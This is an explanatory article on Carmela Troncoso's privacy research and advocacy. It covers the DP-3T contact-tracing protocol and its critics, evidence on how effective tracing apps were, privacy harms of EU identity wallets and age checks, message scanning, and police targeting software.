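Serge Vaudenay, a cryptographer at EPFL, published his first criticism, *Analysis of DP3T* (2020), five days after the first public version of the protocol. He warned that DP-3T could expose sick people who reported their diagnosis, and that some of its privacy protections might backfire. In August, he and Vuagnoux added in *Lessons from SwissCovid* (2020) that attackers could inject false alerts and trace users, and that people who reported an infection "essentially go public".

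An attacker can trigger false alerts by relaying Bluetooth codes, without breaking the cryptography. For example, a student who wants to postpone an exam could have an accomplice record codes in the queue outside a test centre and send them to a transmitter in the lecture hall. If somebody in the queue then tests positive and uploads their key, the phones in the hall show a warning. In the simplest version of DP-3T, the attacker must replay a code on the day it was recorded, and in the second version, before the code changes, at most 15 minutes later. Troncoso and colleagues accept that no system of this kind can stop someone from relaying codes live.

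An attacker can identify an infected person by combining the published keys with a diary or a camera. Bob could do this with his modified app, and a shopkeeper could do it with a Bluetooth receiver by the till. Roca called such local identification trivial. Apple and Google hide the stored codes from apps and users, so Bob can't search his phone's memory afterwards, but the shopkeeper can still collect codes with a separate receiver.

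The DP-3T team replied to Vaudenay's first paper point by point. It said that eight of the 12 risks he listed also applied to centralised systems and that three relied on attacks that did not work. The last one required physical access to a phone, and the team thought it could reduce that risk. The team argued in its white paper that friends and family will usually hear about a diagnosis anyway, and that an attacker can't name a passing stranger. The people who could still be identified are those who share a routine with the attacker, such as fellow passengers on a daily bus. Identifying them would probably break data protection law.

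This reply is right that every warning system reveals some information, but it is less convincing about how much. The shopkeeper needs one receiver and a list that anyone can download, while an attack on a centralised system needs many accounts, which the operator might notice. Vaudenay likewise argued in *Centralized or Decentralized?* (2020) that nobody can detect these attacks on decentralised systems. But he concluded that neither design protected privacy well enough, and did not side with PEPP-PT.

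To defend against eavesdroppers, the team proposed splitting each code into pieces and broadcasting them one at a time. A phone within five metres would collect enough pieces in five minutes more than 99.9% of the time. An eavesdropper with ordinary equipment 16 metres away would succeed less than 1% of the time. But this would probably have required changes to phones' Bluetooth chips, which was unrealistic during a pandemic.

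### Did the warnings help?

In May 2020 Troncoso told Reuters that the app was "a very big bet" and that it was hard to say whether it would work. She saw this as "all the more reason not to create a new, invasive technology". The app's privacy protections later made its effectiveness hard to evaluate, because nobody held a central record of warnings.

In her January 2021 talk, Troncoso reported that the Swiss app had 1.87 million active users, about 22% of the population. A warning is possible only if both people have the app, which would be true of about 5% of encounters (0.22 × 0.22) if users were spread evenly. The true share was probably higher, since people who install such an app tend to know each other. In December 2020, about 18,000 infected users uploaded their keys, equal to 15% of the country's positive PCR tests.

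She also cited research from the canton of Zurich in autumn 2020, in which 80% of infected app users uploaded their codes. For people exposed outside their household, who made up about 70% of cases, the app's warning came about a day sooner. This is the most encouraging Swiss result, because a day matters when people are contagious before they feel ill. But the research observed people who had chosen to install the app, and they may already have been more careful than others. Her slides also list "22% sent quarantine" and one in ten testing positive after a notification, but they don't make clear what either number is a share of, and neither measures how many infections the app prevented.

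The best evidence on that question comes from England and Wales, where Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues (2021, *Nature*) studied the NHS COVID-19 app from its launch in September 2020 to the end of that year. About 16.5 million people, 28% of the population, used it regularly, and it sent about 1.7 million warnings. Around 6% of the people it warned later developed symptoms and tested positive, similar to the rate among contacts found by human tracers. Wymant and colleagues estimated that the app had prevented 284,000 cases using a model based on the number of warnings, and 594,000 by comparing neighbouring areas with different levels of use. Areas where more people install an app may differ in other ways, so the lower estimate seems safer, though it depends on assumptions about how people behaved after a warning.

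The NHS app's results show that an app could help without a central database of contacts, which was the bet Troncoso had described. The app used Apple and Google's system, so the results support DP-3T's general approach, but not the team's own protocol or SwissCovid. They also don't show that decentralised apps work better than centralised ones, since a centralised app with as many users might have prevented just as many cases. Switzerland switched SwissCovid off on 1 April 2022, around the time most European countries suspended their apps.

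Troncoso joined the Swiss National COVID-19 Science Task Force, which advised the government during the pandemic. In September 2020, Fortune put her on its 40 Under 40 list for helping to lead the work on DP-3T. The magazine credited the protocol, along with similar ideas from Stanford University's Covid Watch, with helping to guide Apple and Google's design.

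## What has she done and argued since joining the Max Planck Society?

Troncoso became a Max Planck director on 1 March 2025, a post that lets her choose her own research topics and lead her own department. SPRING now works at both the Max Planck institute and EPFL in Lausanne, and *On the (Privacy) Harms of the European Digital Identity Framework* (Knabenhans, Veitch et al., 2026) lists her under both. Many of her arguments since the move concern harms that remain even when a privacy technology works as promised.

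### Privacy washing

In her second week as director, Troncoso helped run a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German meeting centre for computer scientists. The 23 participants, including lawyers and regulators, discussed privacy washing, which means using a PET to make a harmful or intrusive product look protective. *PETs and AI*, the seminar report by De Cristofaro, Shrishak and colleagues, cites Apple's plan to scan photos on people's phones, which Apple later withdrew.

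In her Dagstuhl talk, Troncoso revised her own earlier work. She had made data minimisation the first step in privacy engineering in 2011 and added minimising trust in 2015. She now argued that minimising data or trust does not necessarily minimise harm, and that engineers should minimise purposes, meaning the things anyone can do with a system. For example, a car park could count its free spaces by filming number plates and encrypting the recordings, but whoever holds the key could later use them to track drivers. A pressure sensor under each space counts cars just as well and is useless for tracking.

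Troncoso said that some harms come from a system's goal, so no design can remove them, and whoever deploys the system has to accept them as a risk. She also said that the field lacks definitions for the harms of function creep, in which a system built for one use gradually acquires others.

She and four other participants then looked at where the harm can lie. Sometimes the purpose is harmful, such as profiling people, even if the company does it with encrypted data. Sometimes the purpose is legitimate, but the company builds the system in a harmful way and uses a PET to hide this. Sometimes the company misleads people about the PET, for example by falsely advertising end-to-end encryption.

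Gürses told the seminar how Amazon created its Sidewalk network in 2021 by remotely turning Echo and Ring devices in people's homes into gateways that connect other companies' products to its cloud. PETs let Amazon make narrow privacy promises to the devices' owners, while the network covered 90% of the US population and gave Amazon more power over the manufacturers that use it.

But somebody has to decide which purposes are harmful. It is fairly easy to show that an advertisement is false, but much harder to agree about targeted advertising, which pays for services that many people use for free. Engineers have no special authority to settle that question, though they can point out that encrypting the data doesn't settle it.

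### What a perfect identity wallet would still reveal

The European Digital Identity Wallet is a test of this argument. A wallet stores official credentials, such as proof of age, so that people can use them online and in person. EU member states must offer one by the end of 2026, according to *Enabling Anonymous Credentials for Digital Identity Wallets* (Bormann and Lehmann, 2026).

Knabenhans and colleagues, including Troncoso, wanted to know which harms PETs could prevent. They first described an ideal wallet that reveals only what its job requires. No cryptography can remove what even this wallet reveals. A companion workshop paper by six of the same seven researchers, Chatel, Knabenhans and colleagues, in *On Digital Identity Frameworks and Wallets and their Privacy Harms to Consumers*, applies the method to age checks:

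1. An authority decides which services have to check ages.
2. The state issues the user a credential containing their age.
3. A website asks whether the user is above a threshold *n*.
4. The user can look into the request and refuse it.
5. If the user agrees, the website receives *f*(age), which is 1 if the user is old enough and 0 if not, and decides whether to let them in.

The researchers then draw "harm trees". The harm is at the top, the abilities that could cause it are in the middle, and the parts of the system that create those abilities are at the bottom. One tree is about discrimination, and one of its branches runs through profiling. For example, suppose Ana, who is 68, buys wine from an online shop that must check she is over 18. The shop could profile her using any of the following, or a combination:

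| What the shop learns | Where it comes from | Can the wallet's PETs remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's ID number, which links all her visits | A crude design that sends the whole document | Yes |
| Cookies and other traces of her browser | Doing the check online | No |
| That she is over 18 | The purpose of the check | No |

A wallet with good PETs therefore removes the first row. The shop can still recognise Ana's browser and add "verified adult" to her profile. That alone reveals little, since nearly all wine buyers are adults. But Chatel and colleagues point out that EU rules do not enforce limits on what a service may ask. If the shop also asks whether Ana is over 65, it can charge older customers more. The branch is also more convincing for children, because a site that admits only under-16s would know for certain its users are minors, and advertisers could target them.

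The tree's other branch covers exclusion. The EU wallet is tied to one device, which could shut out people who share a phone. More advanced PETs may also require hardware that some people don't have, or push them towards Apple and Google phones. Switzerland issues credentials in batches, which creates a different problem. If the government obtained a website's access logs, it could match them to the credentials it had issued and find out who had visited.

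A harm tree shows how a harm could happen but not how likely or serious it is. Chatel and colleagues identified seven harms from age checks, including censorship and a greater risk of fraud, but leave open whether there are others.

Defenders of wallets could reply that people already have to prove who they are. They send passport scans to banks and landlords, and any of those copies can leak. A wallet that shares only the information a service needs would be much safer, and Chatel and colleagues accept that good privacy-enhancing technologies can bring a real wallet close to the ideal one. EU law also requires that services be unable to link a person's uses of the wallet when they don't need to identify the person. Governments could deal with the remaining harms by banning price discrimination and keeping paper alternatives.

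This is a good reply for checks that already take place but a weaker one for new checks, because a wallet makes it easy to ask for proof where nobody asked before. Chatel and colleagues expect certified data to be worth more to data brokers than what people say about themselves, which would give companies another reason to ask.

In *Enhancing Privacy, Neglecting Harms*, Veitch, Shem and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion from news reports of 257 privacy incidents. They found that PETs designed to preserve what a system does also preserve the harms that come with it. Veitch also co-wrote the identity paper, so this study is not independent support. It also excluded data breaches, where PETs probably help most.

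### The dispute over age checks

In March 2026, security and privacy researchers published a joint statement on age assurance, which covers any method of verifying, estimating or inferring an internet user's age. They asked governments to pause its introduction until scientists better understand its effects. Quinn's *Do Age Checks Protect Children, or Put Everyone at Risk?* gives the initial number of signatories as 371, and Techdirt later counted 438 from 32 countries. Troncoso is listed as a contact for the statement, but that does not show how much of it she wrote.

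The signatories argued that people would have to prove their age for routine activities online, far more often than they do offline. Children could get around the checks with borrowed credentials or a VPN, which hides a user's location. Estimating age from faces or behaviour is invasive and biased, and people without the right documents or devices would lose access. People turned away might move to less safe sites. The signatories also saw no good evidence that restricting access improves children's wellbeing.

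The Age Verification Providers Association, which represents companies that sell these checks, replied on 3 March. AVPA (2026) accused the researchers of judging the whole idea by its worst versions. It said a "double-blind" check can confirm that someone is old enough without revealing who they are or letting anyone track them between sites. It added that no safeguard is perfect, and that society does not abolish the drinking age because some bars ignore it. AVPA also argued that even a partial barrier could keep some predators out of children's spaces, and that waiting for scientists to agree leaves children exposed.

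AVPA is right that a check can be useful even if some teenagers evade it. But its recommendations on privacy and exclusion conflict. It recommends anonymous tokens to protect privacy, but suggests document checks, payment cards, phone numbers or face scans for people who can't get one. The people with the fewest documents might therefore have to give up the most data. It would deal with VPNs by looking for suspicious technical and behavioural signs, which also means more monitoring.

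On wellbeing, AVPA cites research linking early exposure to pornography and self-harm content with later problems. This research gives reason to worry about the content, but it doesn't show that age checks reduce the harm. AVPA sensibly suggests learning from the checks already running in Britain and Australia, but Troncoso's earlier warning that digital infrastructure is hard to remove applies here too.

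EU policy has moved away from a pause. On 17 September 2026 the European Commission proposed the Kids Act, which would set a minimum age of 15 to open a social media account. Children from 13 could use a restricted "mini account" through a parent's account for up to an hour a day, according to Smalley (2026), in *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*. Many other online services would have to either check users' ages or remove features that are risky for young people.

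The Act still needs the approval of the European Parliament and the member states. On 1 December, *Vier unbequeme Fragen an den Kids Act* (Meineck, 2026) summarised a critique of the draft Act by Michael Veale, a law and technology scholar who had attended the Dagstuhl seminar. Veale thinks the draft could cover Slack and Chess.com, and he wants the Commission to withdraw and rework it.

### Scanning private messages

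Troncoso's campaign against message scanning began before she moved to the Max Planck Society. End-to-end encryption prevents a messaging company from reading what its users send, so some governments want software on the phone to check messages before they are encrypted, which is called client-side scanning. In EPFL's *Client-side scanning is like bugs in our pockets*, Troncoso, who had co-written a report on the technique, said that encryption "means nothing" if a phone has already scanned the content. Her EPFL colleague Ana-Maria Cretu discussed the conflict between safety and privacy for a general audience in EPFL's *How to detect criminal activities on Signal or WhatsApp?* (2025).

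The EU has debated scanning for images of child sexual abuse for years, under a proposal that critics call "chat control". In September 2025 hundreds of scientists signed an open letter against mandatory scanning. CyberInsider counted 502 signatories and named Troncoso as one of them. The signatories warned that scanning software would give attackers a new way into phones, according to heise online's *400 scientists speak out against chat control*.

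Her role in a second letter, that November, is clearer. Her employer calls her one of its authors, and heise online's *Cybersecurity Experts* reported that she was one of 18 signatories. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, was about to drop mandatory scanning but let companies scan voluntarily. The signatories welcomed the change but opposed extending scans to text and video, as well as mandatory age checks for services considered high-risk.

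In the Max Planck Society interview *More monitoring, but not more protection*, Troncoso explained why she thinks scanning for child abuse fails. Software can compare a photo's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images, but changing a few pixels can defeat it. AI can search for new images, but it may also flag a beach photo or a picture of a rash that a parent sends to a doctor. Messages between teenagers starting a relationship can look like grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust to abuse them.

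False alarms matter because abuse images are rare among the images people send. Suppose a service scans 100 million images a day, of which 1,000 show abuse. If its software finds 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, investigators would receive 900 correct reports and about 100,000 false ones each day. Staff could filter the reports first, but then strangers would be looking at private family photos.

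When asked whether client-side scanning is effective, Troncoso answered "no". That seems too strong, because many offenders may not bother to alter their images to avoid detection. The legal scholar Stephan Dreyer, a critic of mass scanning, accepts that scanning messages and cloud storage can find many abuse images. He objects mainly that it searches everyone's private communication, and he prefers targeted orders where there is concrete suspicion (Dreyer, 2026, *EU Extends Voluntary Chat Control*).

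Troncoso objects more broadly to tech solutionism, the belief that a technical product can solve a social or political problem. Abuse images exist because people abuse children, so she wants governments to focus on education about consent and online safety, and on hotlines that support victims. These measures could prevent future abuse, but they wouldn't remove the images already circulating, and the victims shown in them have a reasonable claim to technical help as well.

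The Council adopted its position on voluntary scanning on 26 November 2025, according to TechRadar's *A disaster waiting to happen*. Temporary rules had already allowed such scanning, but they lapsed in April 2026. In July the European Parliament cleared the way for their return, with an exemption for end-to-end encrypted chats. Negotiations on a permanent law were due to resume after the summer.

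### AI and the police

Troncoso's recent comments on AI are about software used to judge people, whether by estimating their ages, looking for abuse, moderating online conversations or picking out targets for the police. She discussed policing in *We all leave digital footprints on the internet*, an interview the Max Planck Society published on 27 April 2026. She relied on news reports for her account of two police systems, and noted that she is not a lawyer.

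The first system is ELITE, which US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) reportedly uses to find migrants who may not have residence permits. The software company Palantir reportedly built it. According to Troncoso, ELITE draws on public and private sources, such as bills, social media posts and family links. It estimates how likely a person is to be a target for ICE and how likely they are to live at a given address. Police normally identify a suspect first and then get a court order for information. ELITE reverses this by searching data about everyone to find targets.

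German police use Vera, another Palantir system. Troncoso said it searches only police records, so she does not consider it a light version of ELITE. But she thinks it shares some of ELITE's problems, because it reuses, without their consent, data that people gave for other reasons, and will make more mistakes about some groups than others. She considers both systems disproportionate because they put innocent people under surveillance and harm them.

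She also said that, as she understands it, the General Data Protection Regulation prohibits reusing such records to train AI. This legal argument is doubtful because a separate EU directive covers most data processing by the police.

Her main claim is that no automated targeting system can be proportionate. One reason is that these systems make mistakes. If ELITE gives 10,000 addresses a score of 90%, and the scores are accurate, about 1,000 of those addresses will be wrong. The other reason is that nobody can find out why such a system makes its mistakes. This may not hold for every system, because anyone can check a simple points-based score if the police publish how it works.

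Supporters of these tools could answer that witnesses and detectives also make mistakes and have biases, and that software at least leaves a record that a court can examine. A quick search of existing records might also prevent an attack or find a kidnapped child. An error does little harm if an officer checks each result before acting, but a great deal if the next step is a raid.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court took a position between these views in 2023. It found the rules for automated police data analysis in Hesse and Hamburg unconstitutional, but held that such analysis can be justified if the law sets strict enough limits on the data, the methods and the dangers for which police may use it. On this view, whether a tool is proportionate depends on how the police use it, so Troncoso's claim is probably too broad. Her claim is much more convincing for ELITE, which she describes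 as searching everyone's data before there is a suspect, than for a search of police records after a specific threat.
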